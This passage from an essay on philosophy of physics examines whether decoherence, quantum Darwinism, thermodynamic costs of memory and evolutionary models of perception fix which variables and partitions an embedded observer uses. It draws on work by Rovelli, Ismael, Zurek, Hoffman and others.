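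Rovelli answers a similar complaint in his paper on time's arrow. He traces the low entropy of the past to the way we interact with the world, then asks whether this merely shifts the problem to explaining why we belong to such a peculiar system. He concedes that it does, but argues that the new problem is easier, just as it is easier to explain why the Earth rotates than why the whole cosmos would. He offers no support for the idea that our variables are simply the natural ones, since he thinks "natural" too often means just what we are used to.

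However, many couplings don't come from anybody's decision. Haemoglobin in human blood binds oxygen but not nitrogen, so the body distinguishes the two gases without the person choosing to. But a variable can affect people without their being able to tell its value. The urge to breathe comes mostly from a build-up of carbon dioxide, so people in pure nitrogen often pass out without feeling short of breath. The lack of oxygen can kill them even though it is barely in their accessible set.

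We could also choose variables by how the gas itself behaves, without reference to an observer. In *Time, and Time Again (in Thermal Physics)*, Robertson argues that physicists should stop justifying coarse-graining by the imprecision of our measurements. If imprecision were the reason, the difference between past and future that appears under coarse-graining should vanish as instruments improve. She proposes that a good coarse-graining has autonomous dynamics, meaning that its variables evolve by rules of their own. The average position of all philosophers of science fails this test, because nobody can predict how it will change without looking at the individual philosophers. A partition that passes is closed, meaning that its present macrostate determines its later macrostate without further detail from the microstate.

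This argument could make energy special in a world without observers, and it rules out most of the silly partitions, but it doesn't favour Alice's variables over Bob's. While the air sits undisturbed in its box, or pushes on an ordinary piston, the current values of either set of variables are enough to predict their future values. Once the filtered pistons are in place, Bob's variables fail, because he can't use them to predict that the weight will rise. Whether a partition is closed therefore depends on what else is interacting with the gas. Observers with poor variables, like Bob, can discover that they have missed something and use this to improve their variables, but only if something in their surroundings responds to the difference between the gases.

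### Is the arrow of causation only in the lens?

In *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation* (2023), the philosopher Jenann Ismael gives a fuller account of where an observer's couplings come from. She asks why causes seem to affect the future and never the past, when the classical laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time. She uses the interventionist account of causation, on which A causes B if someone could change B by intervening to change A. For example, smoking and smoker's breath are both correlated with lung cancer, but only giving up smoking lowers the risk. This account does not require B to come later than A.

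Ismael finds that the asymmetry appears when we describe the universe by its thermodynamic macrostate and add that it began in a state of very low entropy. Given that beginning, the present macrostate settles almost everything about the past that has left a macroscopic trace. Someone walking along a beach today can change where there will be footprints tomorrow, but not where people walked yesterday, which the footprints already in the sand show. The future has no matching low-entropy condition, so effects can spread freely in that direction.

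The asymmetry disappears when a system is described by its microstates. This might suggest that the arrow of causation comes only from the choice of coarse-graining, and that a different choice would give a different arrow. Ismael agrees that a coarse-graining with a different arrow is mathematically possible. One can take all the trajectories that leave an ordinary macrostate, reverse them, and use the points they pass through to define a new macrostate. This macrostate would be a tangle of fine threads scattered through phase space.

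Ismael objects that this puts us outside the world, like Alexei with his video game. She thinks we should instead ask which perspectives a physical agent could have. An agent needs sensors and actuators, and it must distinguish what it sees from what it does and learn from the results. All of this uses energy. Ismael cites a model by Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel in which the internal arrow of any such agent points in the direction of increasing entropy.

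That explains which way agents face, but not why agents exist. Ismael compares them to turbines in a dam, which turn with the current because of how they work but exist because there is a current to exploit. She argues that evolution likewise produces creatures that sense macroscopic variables because those are the ones that carry usable information. On this view there is "nothing accidental about our perspective", since natural selection determines which variables we are physically coupled to.

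Ismael supports this with a model by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith of when an organism benefits from responding to a cue. For example, a sea moss can grow spikes against slugs. Suppose slugs are present one day in ten, and the moss loses 5 units if it lacks spikes on such a day and 1 unit if it grows them needlessly. It then loses an average of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units a day if it never grows spikes, and 0.9 if it always does. If it instead follows a chemical cue that is right with probability r, whether or not slugs are present, its average loss is (1 − r) × 1.4. The moss therefore does better by following the cue only if r is above about 64 per cent. The concentration of a slug's chemical in the water could easily be that reliable. The exact position of one water molecule would be useless as a cue, and the moss would gain almost nothing by using it alongside the chemical cue.

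This is a much better answer to "who fits the pistons?" than the engineer. It explains why creatures that nobody designed end up with similar kinds of variables, and it doesn't assume that they want to know about pressure. But it does assume that what matters to them is macroscopic. Ismael claims that once we know the macrostate, the microstate typically adds nothing to our predictions of the *macroscopic* future. Wentworth's claim about macroscopic measurements had the same restriction. The restriction is easy to defend for a moss, since being eaten by a slug is a macroscopic event, but harder to defend for every possible observer.

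Ismael's claim is weaker. She grants that our coarse-graining has no special metaphysical status if we start from the microstates, and that it stands out only when we look for a level of description that can support gathering and using information. She calls this position "thoughtful" perspectivalism. A glib perspectivalist says that someone in rose-coloured glasses is projecting the rosiness onto the world, while a thoughtful one allows that the glasses may pick out good things that are really there. Ismael also leaves open Rovelli's more radical conjecture that another subsystem of our world might interact with it through variables for which time's arrow points the other way.

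## Are an observer's memories selected by the same physics as the things it observes?

Ismael relied on natural selection to explain why creatures track macroscopic variables. The physicist Wojciech Zurek argues more directly that the process that makes some states of an object stable also makes some states of a memory stable, which limits what an observer can keep records of. This is the most literal version of the embedded-observer reply, because it applies one mechanism to both the observer and the thing observed. The mechanism comes from quantum mechanics, which allows many more states than classical physics does.

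### How interference disappears

Take a quantum system with two states, 0 and 1, such as an atom whose magnetism points up or down. Quantum mechanics also allows combinations of the two, called superpositions. Two of them are

|+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2.

Measuring whether a system in either of these states is 0 or 1 gives each answer half the time. But measuring whether a system in the + state is + or − gives "+" every time. If the system had been in 0 or 1, with nobody knowing which, it would give "+" only half the time. This difference is called interference, and it shows that a superposition is more than ignorance about whether the system is in 0 or 1. Neither pair of states is mathematically more basic, since 0 is itself an equal superposition of + and −.

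Now suppose that a photon bounces off a system in the + state, and that the photon's final state depends on whether the system is 0 or 1. The result is

(|0⟩|E₀⟩ + |1⟩|E₁⟩)/√2,

where E₀ and E₁ are the two possible final states of the photon. The system and the photon are now entangled, meaning that the pair has a definite joint state but neither has a definite state of its own. Someone who measures only the system will find "+" with probability

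P(+) = (1 + z)/2,

where z is the overlap between E₀ and E₁ (taken here to be an ordinary real number). It is 1 if the photon ends up the same either way, and 0 if the two final states are perfectly distinguishable.

When many photons bounce off the system, their overlaps multiply. If each has an overlap of 0.9, a hundred photons reduce z to about 0.00003, and the chance of finding "+" falls to 50.001 per cent. The system now behaves almost exactly as if it were in 0 or 1 and nobody knew which. This loss of interference is called decoherence, and it happens whether or not anyone detects the photons.

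A system that starts in 0, by contrast, is still in 0 after the hundredth photon. Zurek calls such stable states pointer states, after the needle on a measuring instrument. Physicists say the environment "monitors" the 0-or-1 variable, which means only that different values leave different traces on it. If the photons had responded to + and − instead, those would have been the pointer states.

The form of the interaction therefore selects the stable states. Schlosshauer (2004), in *Decoherence, the measurement problem, and interpretations of quantum mechanics*, explains that these states look familiar for everyday objects because physical interactions depend on only a few quantities, such as position, momentum and charge. Even the faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe decoheres a speck of dust almost at once. When an object's own motion also matters, the longest-lasting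 states have a fairly definite position and momentum.

The argument from chaos assumed without justification that a "slightly wrong" measurement of a gas is one slightly off in position and velocity. Decoherence gives a physical reason for describing the gas in these variables.

### Memories decohere too

In *Decoherence, Einselection, and the Existential Interpretation* (1998), Zurek points out that an observer's memory is a physical object with an environment of its own, so the only neuron states a brain can preserve for long are pointer states. He calls this view the existential interpretation because it identifies what exists, for an observer, with the states that survive monitoring by the environment.

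Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly a neuron decoheres. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross a membrane roughly 8 nanometres thick. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and resting, each ion would be in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell. A single collision with a water molecule fixes an ion's position to within about 0.03 nanometres, easily enough to tell inside from outside. A single ion would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds before such a collision, but with a million ions, the first collision comes after about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

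A neuron takes around a thousandth of a second to fire, which is 10¹⁷ times longer. Tegmark also considered microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells that Roger Penrose proposed as the site of quantum computation in the brain, and found a decoherence time of about 10⁻¹³ seconds. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) describes both figures as conservative. They would have to be wrong by many orders of magnitude for a superposition of firing and resting to last long enough to serve as a memory.

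A record helps with prediction only if both the memory and the state it describes are stable. A neuron could keep a stable record that a dust grain was in a particular superposition, but the record would be out of date by the time the neuron finished firing. A record that the grain was on the left of the table would stay useful for much longer. In *Decoherence, Einselection, and the Quantum Origins of the Classical*, Zurek concludes that useful records must be about variables the environment already monitors.

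Zurek also describes how an observer could discover, without being told, which variable in its own memory is reliable. Suppose a memory cell has recorded 0 or 1, and ten other cells read it one after another, with enough time between readings for decoherence to occur. If they read it as 0 or 1, they all agree, so there are two possible sequences of results. If they read it as + or −, both results are equally likely each time, whatever the earlier results, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences.

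Decoherence doesn't explain why only one result occurs. Interference disappears from the system and the memory taken alone, but it remains in the joint state of everything involved, which still contains one observer who recorded 0 and another who recorded 1. Zurek answers that these are physically different observers, since "what the observer knows is inseparable from what the observer is". Each has a record of one result and no access to the other. This is close to the many-worlds interpretation, and people who reject that will want a further explanation. The claim about which records can last doesn't depend on explaining why only one result occurs.

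The answer depends on the kind of observer. Zurek speculates in a footnote that a "truly quantum observer", which processed information as a quantum computer does, might perceive superpositions that we can't. Such an observer would have to be extremely well isolated, unlike any known animal. But it would still be a physical subsystem under the same laws, so an embedded observer is restricted to our pointer states only if its environment constantly disturbs superpositions.

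### Many copies of the same fact

The account so far allows different observers to have stable records that disagree. Zurek explains why observers agree with a theory he calls quantum Darwinism, because pointer states are the ones that survive and leave many copies of themselves in the environment.

People usually observe an object indirectly, by catching a small fraction of the photons that have bounced off it. Two people photographing the same tree catch different photons, but both sets carry information about where the tree is. Neither photographer disturbs the tree or uses up the other's evidence.

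A small example shows why only some variables spread like this. Suppose three particles have each copied the state of a system that began in +, giving

(|0⟩|000⟩ + |1⟩|111⟩)/√2.

Anyone who reads one particle learns whether the system is 0 or 1. Information about + and − is also there, because + corresponds to |000⟩ + |111⟩ and − to |000⟩ − |111⟩, but these states differ only in a sign, which nobody can detect without all three particles. The record of 0 or 1 is also more robust to errors. With 101 particles, a majority vote still gives the right answer about 0 or 1 after 50 copies have flipped, whereas reversing the sign in a single particle turns the record of + into a record of −.

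Zurek uses this to give a practical test of whether a state exists objectively. Alice prepares some systems and hides her list of their states. Bob measures the systems, then Alice measures them again. If all the lists match, the states existed objectively. Isolated quantum systems fail the test. If Alice prepares a system in + and Bob measures whether it is in 0 or 1, Alice will then find + only half the time. With decoherence, Alice can only keep systems in pointer states, and Bob can learn from the environment which states those are, so the lists match.

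Zhu, Salice and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits*, tested the theory on a chip of superconducting qubits, which are artificial two-state quantum systems. In one run, two linked qubits served as the system and up to ten others as its environment, each coupled to the system with randomly chosen settings. The states of the system still clustered more tightly around two pointer states as the team increased the environment from two qubits to six and then ten.

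A second run used one system qubit, four environment qubits and four auxiliary qubits that could scramble the environment's records. The team measured the mutual information between the system and a fragment of the environment,

I = H(system) + H(fragment) − H(both together),

where H is entropy in bits. If every environment qubit holds a perfect copy, one of them should give 1 bit, which is everything there is to know about whether the system is 0 or 1. A second and third should add nothing. All four should give 2 bits, because the entropy of the whole set is then zero and the extra bit is the information about + and −. At the setting where the copies were best and the scrambling cancelled out, Zhu and colleagues found this pattern: a plateau at about 1 bit, then a jump to about 1.83 with all four qubits. The plateau also survived small departures from that setting.

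Quantum Darwinism closely matches the mathematics from Wentworth and Lorell. Let X₁ and X₂ be two fragments of the environment, such as the photons in two cameras. We can work out the pointer state from either fragment alone, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one fragment from the other, provided that some of the environment is in neither. The pointer state is therefore a natural latent. Quantum Darwinism gives a physical reason to expect such variables, which the theorem alone doesn't. But it shares the theorem's main assumption, since somebody still has to specify the fragments.

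### Who divides the world into systems?

Every calculation above starts from a division between a system and its environment. In the experiment, the team decided which qubits belonged to each and how they interacted. Outside the laboratory, it is less clear what justifies the division.

Kastner (2014), in *'Einselection' of Pointer Observables*, argues that the derivation is circular. ("Einselection" is Zurek's name for the selection of pointer states by the environment.) Kastner examines a model in which the environment consists of N two-state particles. If each is equally likely to be up or down, the overlap after a time t is

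z(t) = cos(2g₁t) × cos(2g₂t) × … × cos(2g_N t),

where each g is the strength of one particle's coupling to the system. When the couplings vary at random, the factors fall out of step, and for a hundred particles the long-run average of z² is about 10⁻³⁰. If all the couplings were equal, z would return to full size at regular intervals. The model also assumes that the particles start out uncorrelated with the system and with one another.

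Kastner objects that these assumptions aren't justified if the whole universe is described by a single quantum state that evolves only by Schrödinger's equation, because everything in such a universe should already be entangled with everything else. Kastner compares this to Ludwig Boltzmann's proof that entropy must increase, which assumed that molecules are uncorrelated before they collide, and so assumed the direction of time it was supposed to explain. Kastner accepts that experiments show decoherence happens, but not that they show it follows from Schrödinger's equation alone.

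In *Classical selection and quantum Darwinism* (2015), Zurek replied that random phases are not essential, because decoherence needs only an outflow of information. Initial correlations make the calculations harder but don't prevent decoherence, which people who build quantum computers know is difficult to avoid. *Interpretation Neutrality in the Classical Domain of Quantum Theory* (2015) suggests a similar response, that decoherence also occurs for a much wider class of starting states, including ones in which the system and environment are already entangled.

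These replies seem to answer the objection about randomness adequately. A hundred equal couplings would be a remarkable coincidence, and assuming that they differ is much weaker than assuming a classical world. But the replies don't answer the other half of the objection. Kastner's *Comment on "Quantum Darwinism, Decoherence, and the Randomness of Quantum Jumps"* (2014) argues that people draw the line between system and environment according to what a human observer could identify and measure.

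The line matters a great deal, as two qubits are enough to show. Suppose the first is the system, the second is its environment, and together they are in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. The system has completely decohered. Now describe the same pair using different parts. Let one part be the value of the first qubit, and the other be whether the two qubits match. The state 00 becomes "0, match" and 11 becomes "1, match", so the joint state is

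(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 × |match⟩.

This description has no entanglement or decoherence, although the physical state has not changed. The first part is in the state + and shows full interference, but testing for it would mean acting on both original qubits at once. We used the same trick to stop temperature from being a natural latent, when we combined the noise from two chunks of gas in a new way.

*Wigner's Isolated Friend* (2019) concludes that selection by the environment can't explain how the world splits into systems, because it already assumes the notion of a system. *A model-theoretic interpretation of environmentally-induced superselection* (2012) credits Zurek with moving the problem of choosing variables from the observer to the environment, but argues that this assumes the environment is already classical. Tegmark's definitions bring the observer back more directly, since the "object"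 is whatever the observer is interested in studying and the "environment" includes everything the observer isn't paying attention to. The neuron calculation depends less on the observer than these definitions suggest, because water molecules hit sodium ions whether or not anyone is paying attention.

Zurek has always been open about assuming that the universe is divided into systems. In 1998 he called the question of what systems are a "looming" issue for the whole programme, though he thought that relying on them was "no sin". His *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2022) makes composite systems one of its basic postulates. He defends this by pointing out that the puzzle he wants to solve can't be stated without them. If the universe had no parts, there would be no measuring instruments and no results to explain. Anyone who asks why Schrödinger's cat is never both alive and dead has already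 distinguished the cat from the atom that might kill it.

This is a fair answer to somebody asking about the cat. It is a much weaker answer to Soto, who asks why we should describe the world using some variables and not others. In that dispute, how we divide the world into parts is one of the things that needs justifying.

Zurek makes the more promising remark that what counts as a system depends on the interactions that hold it together. A molecule, for example, would fall apart if the forces between its atoms weakened. One could try to extend this idea by looking for the division into parts in which each part interacts directly with only a few others. That would also help settle what counts as "far away", the choice that the embedded-observer reply left open at the start. But Schlosshauer reported in 2004 that there was no general criterion for making the division.

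### What remains if we accept the usual division

If we grant that the world consists of particles and larger objects located in space, Zurek's argument eliminates a huge number of rival variables. An object with 300 pointer states has about 10⁹⁰ superpositions that include all 300 in equal amounts and differ only in their plus and minus signs. The object's environment destroys practically all of these superpositions before a neuron could respond, so an observer with a brain like ours can't choose to track them, whatever it cares about.

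But the variables in Soto's challenge don't have to be superpositions. Which half of the box a molecule is in depends only on its position, and each collision passes information about that position to another molecule. By this standard, "left or right" qualifies as well as pressure does. Zurek doesn't claim otherwise. He thinks there is at least tangible evidence that systems exist objectively, whereas coarse-grainings are "completely 'in the eye of the observer'".

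Counting copies separates the pressure from the molecule's position better than decoherence does. Every patch of the wall is under the same pressure, so many observers could read it without interfering with one another. The molecule's position is recorded in the few molecules it has just hit, and within a few more collisions that record is spread across so many others that no small group of them contains it. This difference doesn't depend on what anyone wants to know, though it does depend on treating patches of wall and groups of molecules as the natural places to look for copies. It also depends on the surroundings. Zurek notes that an environment in complete equilibrium can't store such records at all, and that daylight stores them so well because it comes from a small, bright source. If someone shone enough light on the molecule to follow it, its position would have many copies too.

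## Does physics also select the questions an observer asks?

Decoherence and chaos limit what an observer can keep track of, but the charge of circularity was also about queries. If physics determined an observer's variables but not its queries, Soto's complaint would still apply to the queries.

The simplest answer, which Soto gave in the exchange with Wentworth, is that evolved goals should concern partitions an organism can work out from its accessible set, since machinery for pursuing any other goal would not affect its behaviour. For example, a mutant *E. coli* that "wanted" to approach one particular sugar molecule would swim exactly like its neighbours, so natural selection could never favour the mutation.

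This explains why goals and senses match, but not which match occurs. By the same reasoning, a bacterium that could detect only salt would end up with goals about salt. The match is also imperfect. For example, breathing pure nitrogen is dangerous because people need oxygen but don't sense its absence. To argue that physics selects the questions an observer asks, a defender needs a reason why some pairs of senses and goals do better than others.

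### What a useless memory costs

One such reason comes from thermodynamics. In *The thermodynamics of prediction* (2012), Susanne Still, David Sivak and colleagues showed that a physical system wastes energy when its state holds information about the past that doesn't help to predict the future. The system might be a receptor molecule with state s, acted on by a signal x, such as the local concentration of sugar. The system's energy depends on both s and x, which change in turn. First, the signal changes from xₜ to xₜ₊₁ while the system stays in state sₜ, which does work on the system. Then the signal stays fixed while the system settles into a new state and exchanges heat with its surroundings.

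Two quantities describe how good the system's memory is:

I_mem = I(sₜ ; xₜ)

I_pred = I(sₜ ; xₜ₊₁),

where I is mutual information. Memory information is what the system's state reveals about the present signal, and predictive information is what the same state reveals about the next one. Still and colleagues call the difference "nostalgia".

The cost of nostalgia follows in a few lines. The work that could in principle be recovered from the system is its free energy,

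F = average energy − kT × H(s | x),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and H(s | x) is the uncertainty about the system's state that remains for someone who knows the signal. When the signal changes, the work done equals the rise in average energy, because the system hasn't moved yet. Subtracting the rise in free energy cancels the energies and leaves the wasted work:

W_diss = kT × [H(sₜ | xₜ₊₁) − H(sₜ | xₜ)] = kT × (I_mem − I_pred).

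Here information is in natural units, so each bit counts as ln 2.

Suppose a switch copies a signal that is either 0 or 1, and a fair coin sets the signal at every step. The switch holds one bit of information about the present signal and none about the next, so it wastes kT ln 2 of energy at each step, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. If the signal stays the same nine times out of ten, the switch holds 0.53 bits about the next value and wastes less than half as much energy, and if the signal never changes, it wastes none.

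These amounts are tiny, but they add up for a gas. An observer who recorded whether each molecule in the litre box was moving left or right would hold about 2.5 × 10²² bits, and collisions would make most of them useless almost at once. Replacing them all would waste about 72 joules. Replacing them every 0.14 nanoseconds, about once per collision, would take around 500 gigawatts, the output of some 500 large power stations. A record of the total energy of an isolated gas stays correct, so the observer wastes no energy replacing it.

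This constrains queries. The definition of a sufficient statistic required someone to choose y, the thing to be predicted. Here the physics determines y, which is the next value of whatever signal is acting on the system.

### Which signal, and how much pressure?

But the result holds for any signal, so it doesn't favour one over another. Still and colleagues assume nothing about the signal's statistics except that the system has no effect on it. A detector that responded to the position of a single molecule would obey the same equation as one that responded to pressure.

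The detector might even do quite well. In still air, collisions slow a molecule's movement across a ten-centimetre box, so one second after an observation it is in the same half about 95 per cent of the time. A one-bit record of "left or right" so loses only about 0.29 bits in a second, less than the switch loses in one step when its signal stays the same nine times out of ten. Avoiding nostalgia favours variables that change slowly, and the partition in Soto's challenge is not especially fast.

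A system can also avoid nostalgia by remembering nothing. A brick doesn't respond to sugar, so it wastes no work on outdated information about sugar. Still and colleagues rule this out by pointing to biological functions that require some correspondence between an organism and its environment, and then ask how efficient the memory can be. But the function determines what the memory has to be about, which is close to assuming the query.

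It is also uncertain how strongly selection acts against nostalgia. Splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel, releases about 0.5 electronvolts, roughly the energy lost to 29 useless bits. Still and colleagues note that some molecular motors are almost perfectly efficient, which suggests that energy matters a great deal at that scale, but they acknowledge that robustness and sensitivity matter too.

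Nostalgia also accounts for only part of the energy a system wastes. Suppose the signal always alternates between 0 and 1. The switch's state then predicts the next value perfectly, so its nostalgia is zero, yet it still gives off heat each time it flips to follow the signal. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, found that nostalgia accounts for all the wasted energy in simple models when the signal changes very slowly, but not in general. An observer in a changing world also can't simply eliminate nostalgia. According to *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a system in a steady state has exactly as much nostalgia per step as it gains in new information about its environment.

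Physics without natural selection might even favour dissipation over efficiency. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) compares the result with work on matter driven by an external energy source. Among outcomes that have similar energies and are about equally easy to reach, the more likely ones have histories that dissipated work more reliably. The pressure for efficiency therefore has to come from competition between organisms, and organisms compete over much more than energy.

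The equation also assumes that the system doesn't affect the signal, which is a problem when the query is something the observer wants to control, because controlling it means affecting it. The equation fits a receptor that tracks the sugar level around it much better than it fits an animal that eats the sugar.

### Perception tuned to payoff

If natural selection rewards whatever helps an organism reproduce, it might favour senses that reveal little about how the world is organised. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman defends this view, which he calls the interface theory of perception. The name comes from the computer desktop, where a blue rectangular icon helps people use a file although the file itself is neither blue nor rectangular.

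Hoffman's group tested the idea with evolutionary games. In the simulations that Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, describe, two players in turn choose among three territories, each holding between 1 and 100 units of a resource. In one version, the payoff is highest at 50 units and falls off on both sides, as it might for salt or water. Three kinds of player compete:

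- "Truth" sees the exact quantity in each territory.
- The "critical realist" sees three colours that preserve the order of the quantities, so that every green territory has more than every yellow one.
- The "interface" player also sees three colours, but these follow the payoff. Very low and very high quantities look the same because both are bad.

When using information carried no penalty, the truth player won, averaging 63 to 66 points depending on its opponent, against 61 to 63 for the interface player and 58 to 60 for the critical realist. But Mark and colleagues also deducted points for each bit a player used. Once these deductions exceeded about 4.3 per cent of the truth player's payoff, the interface player drove both of the others to extinction. The interface player also always beat the critical realist, which is a more informative comparison because both had three colours and so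 lost the same number of points.

Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, in *The interface theory of perception*, report a further simulation by Justin Mark in which perception itself evolves. Robots collect cans on a grid where each square holds between 0 and 10. The payoffs for 0 to 10 cans are, in order, 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0. A robot sees each square only as red or green, and its genes determine which quantities get which colour, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible colour assignments. After 500 generations, all the skilled robots saw 0, 1, 9 and 10 cans as one colour and 2 to 8 cans as the other. Squares with 2 to 8 cans were worth 6.6 points on average, and the rest 0.5. Splitting the quantities into 0–5 and 6–10 would have given averages of 4.8 and 3.8, making colour a much poorer guide to payoff.

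Hoffman and colleagues conclude that perception tracks the truth only when the payoff always rises, or always falls, with the quantity. They extend this to space, time and physical objects, which they take to be the desktop and icons of our species. The simulations can't support that extension, because the designers chose the only variable the robots respond to, the number of cans. An interface robot groups the values of this variable oddly, but no robot could have evolved to track a different one. The result concerns which partition selection favours for a given variable, not which variables there are.

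Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2021), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, replaced the simulations with a theorem. They compare an animal that first estimates the true state of the world with one that simply maximises its expected payoff, and prove that the second does consistently better. Suppose a berry has a 60 per cent chance of being food, which gains the animal 1 point, and a 40 per cent chance of being poison, which loses it 10. An animal that settles on the likeliest state takes the berry to be food and eats it. An animal that calculates the average payoff, 0.6 − 4 = −3.4, leaves it alone. But the first animal goes wrong because it discards the uncertainty, and an animal that truthfully represented the world as "60 per cent food, 40 per cent poison" would leave the berry alone too. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) objects to the theorem on different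 grounds, arguing that seeing things in space requires truthful internal models, so that "fitness needs truth".

The interface theory only partly undermines the embedded-observer reply. It is consistent with the claim that an observer doesn't choose its partition, since selection determines it. But Mark and colleagues stress that usefulness depends on each organism's needs. Dung is food for a fly but worthless to a hungry person, for example, so two species should perceive the same environment differently.

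### What happens when an animal wants several things

Hoffman's robots only do one job. The philosopher Manolo Martínez drops this restriction in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, with a model based on bark beetles, which choose a tree by both its smell and the colour of its bark. The strength of a smell runs from 0 to 1, and the best trees have a smell near 0.2 if their bark is dark and near 0.8 if it is light. The beetle sorts trees into four categories by smell, and sees the colour of the bark separately.

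With a single best value, as in Hoffman's games, an interface strategy scores 0.67 and the best order-preserving strategy scores 0.48. With two kinds of bark, each with its own best value, the order-preserving strategy wins by 0.66 to 0.44. If 0.2 and 0.8 both smell "good", as they do under the interface strategy, the beetle often goes to a tree that would be good only if its bark were the other colour. With an order-preserving sense of smell, it picks the weakest smell among dark trees and the strongest among light ones. Martínez found that order-preserving perception wins once the two best values are more than about 0.15 apart. When they are closer, the beetle is in effect looking for the same value on both kinds of bark, and the interface strategy wins.

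*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) rebuilds Mark's simulation with many tasks. Its example is a frog whose eggs need moderately salty water but which eats larvae that live in fresh water. If the frog saw only "good for eggs" and "bad for eggs", it couldn't tell fresh water from brine, since both are bad for its eggs, and it would go hungry.

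The simulation has 11 quantities, two colours and populations of 1,000 agents. In each of 100 rounds, an agent chooses among several quantities under a payoff function drawn from a fixed set. It knows which payoff function applies and can choose accordingly, but its colours stay the same. Agents then reproduce in proportion to their total payoff, with occasional mutations, for 1,500 generations.

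With one payoff function, an order-preserving strategy came to dominate in only 8 per cent of runs. With five functions the figure was 12 per cent, with 200 it was more than half, and with 2,000 it was 97 per cent. Order-preserving strategies make up only about 1 per cent of the possible ones, so they didn't win by being easy to find. The variety of payoff functions matters more than their number, since order-preserving strategies dominated every run when there were only two functions that barely overlapped.

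Angelucci and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*. When they add environmental change to Hoffman's model, partly accurate perception becomes more successful. Wentworth likewise argues that agents who learn their goals late have reason to track widely useful variables.

Berke and colleagues' argument relies on the view that human goals don't alter what people see, which they acknowledge is controversial. If colours could change with the goal, each goal could have its own interface, and the pressure towards order would disappear. They also concede that a dung beetle, which may have only one purpose for its ball of dung, might fit Hoffman's theory.

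### Ordered by what?

These results answer Hoffman's simulations convincingly, but how much they help a defender of natural abstractions depends on how Berke and colleagues define "truth". They count a strategy as true if it preserves the order of the 11 quantities. They also give neighbouring quantities similar payoffs, and they say that no strategy would have an advantage if payoffs varied randomly from one quantity to the next.

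The result depends mostly on that assumption. Suppose someone shuffled the 11 quantities and drew payoff functions that varied smoothly along the shuffled order. Nothing else in the simulation depends on the original order, so evolution would favour strategies that preserved the shuffled one. Having many goals therefore leads perception towards whichever variable the payoffs for those goals vary smoothly with.

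A world without any such order shows what many goals achieve on their own. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) examines a world with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and three tasks: name the first digit, name the second, or say whether they differ. With one task, the choice of partition matters more than the amount of information it keeps. For the first task, a partition by the first digit keeps one bit and gives the right answer every time. A partition that merges only 00 with 10 keeps 1.5 bits on average, but gives the right answer only 75 per cent of the time.

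An observer that has to get both digits right every time must distinguish all four states, so having a variety of goals does favour a fuller description. But if the observer can distinguish only two groups of states, as in Berke's simulation, and faces all three tasks equally often, the best partitions separate one state from the other three. There are four of these, each scoring 75 per cent on every task, and none preserves either digit. Partitioning by either digit, or by whether the digits differ, averages 67 per cent, because it solves one task perfectly and doesn't help with the other two. In this case, an observer with more goals still doesn't arrive at the variables that the designers used to describe the world.

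A defender can reply that real payoffs are smooth for physical reasons, not because anyone decided they should be. Slightly saltier water makes a frog's egg lose water only slightly faster, so an egg that survives at 10 grams of salt per litre will very probably survive at 10.1. The egg's survival has no similar relation to the exact position of one salt ion.

This is the best physical argument for limiting queries, and it seems right about frogs. It works because an egg is a large object that exchanges water with its surroundings through vastly many molecular collisions, so only their combined effect matters. Physics explains why the frog has queries about salinity, but the explanation starts from the kind of body a frog has.

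## Could any partition have its own observer?

A frog's body explains why frogs respond to salinity, but other bodies might respond to different things. A critic can therefore accept the whole embedded-observer reply, including the claim that physics determines each observer's accessible set and even its queries, and still object that any partition might have its own observer. Perhaps some arrangement of matter could respond to the parity of a digit in a molecule's speed, keep records of that parity, and survive or fall apart depending on it. The same physics would then make parity relevant to this observer and pressure irrelevant. If every partition could have such an observer, choosing an observer would amount to choosing a partition, and the reply would only have moved the choice from the partition to the observer.

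How much this matters depends on how many partitions could have observers. Rovelli's work on the direction of time gives the most concrete reason to think that very many could.

### A thousand balls in a box

Rovelli imagines N distinguishable large balls bouncing around a box that runs from x = −1 to x = 1. He then adds 2ᴺ small balls, one for each subset of the large ones. The small balls have almost no mass and don't affect one another. The large balls in each subset attract the corresponding small ball towards their mean position, and the other large balls have no effect on it. Each small ball therefore interacts with the gas only through that mean, and the gas has an entropy relative to that ball.

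Suppose that N = 1,000 and the gas is thoroughly mixed. At noon, about 500 balls happen to be in the right half of the box. Paint them yellow. Their mean position is then about 0.5. An hour later each yellow ball could be anywhere, so their mean is close to 0. A single ball's position has a standard deviation of 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, so the mean of 500 balls will typically be within

0.577/√500 ≈ 0.026

of the centre. The macrostate with a mean of 0.5 is more than 10⁸⁸ times smaller than the one with a mean of 0. Relative to the small ball coupled to the yellow balls, entropy has therefore risen by about 200 in natural units.

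We can also paint red the balls that will be in the left half at one o'clock. (A ball can have both colours.) Their mean position is close to 0 at noon and about −0.5 at one o'clock, so relative to the small ball coupled to them, entropy has *fallen* by the same amount. Both small balls are in the same box and interact with the same motion. An ordinary observer who measured only the density of the gas would find almost no change.

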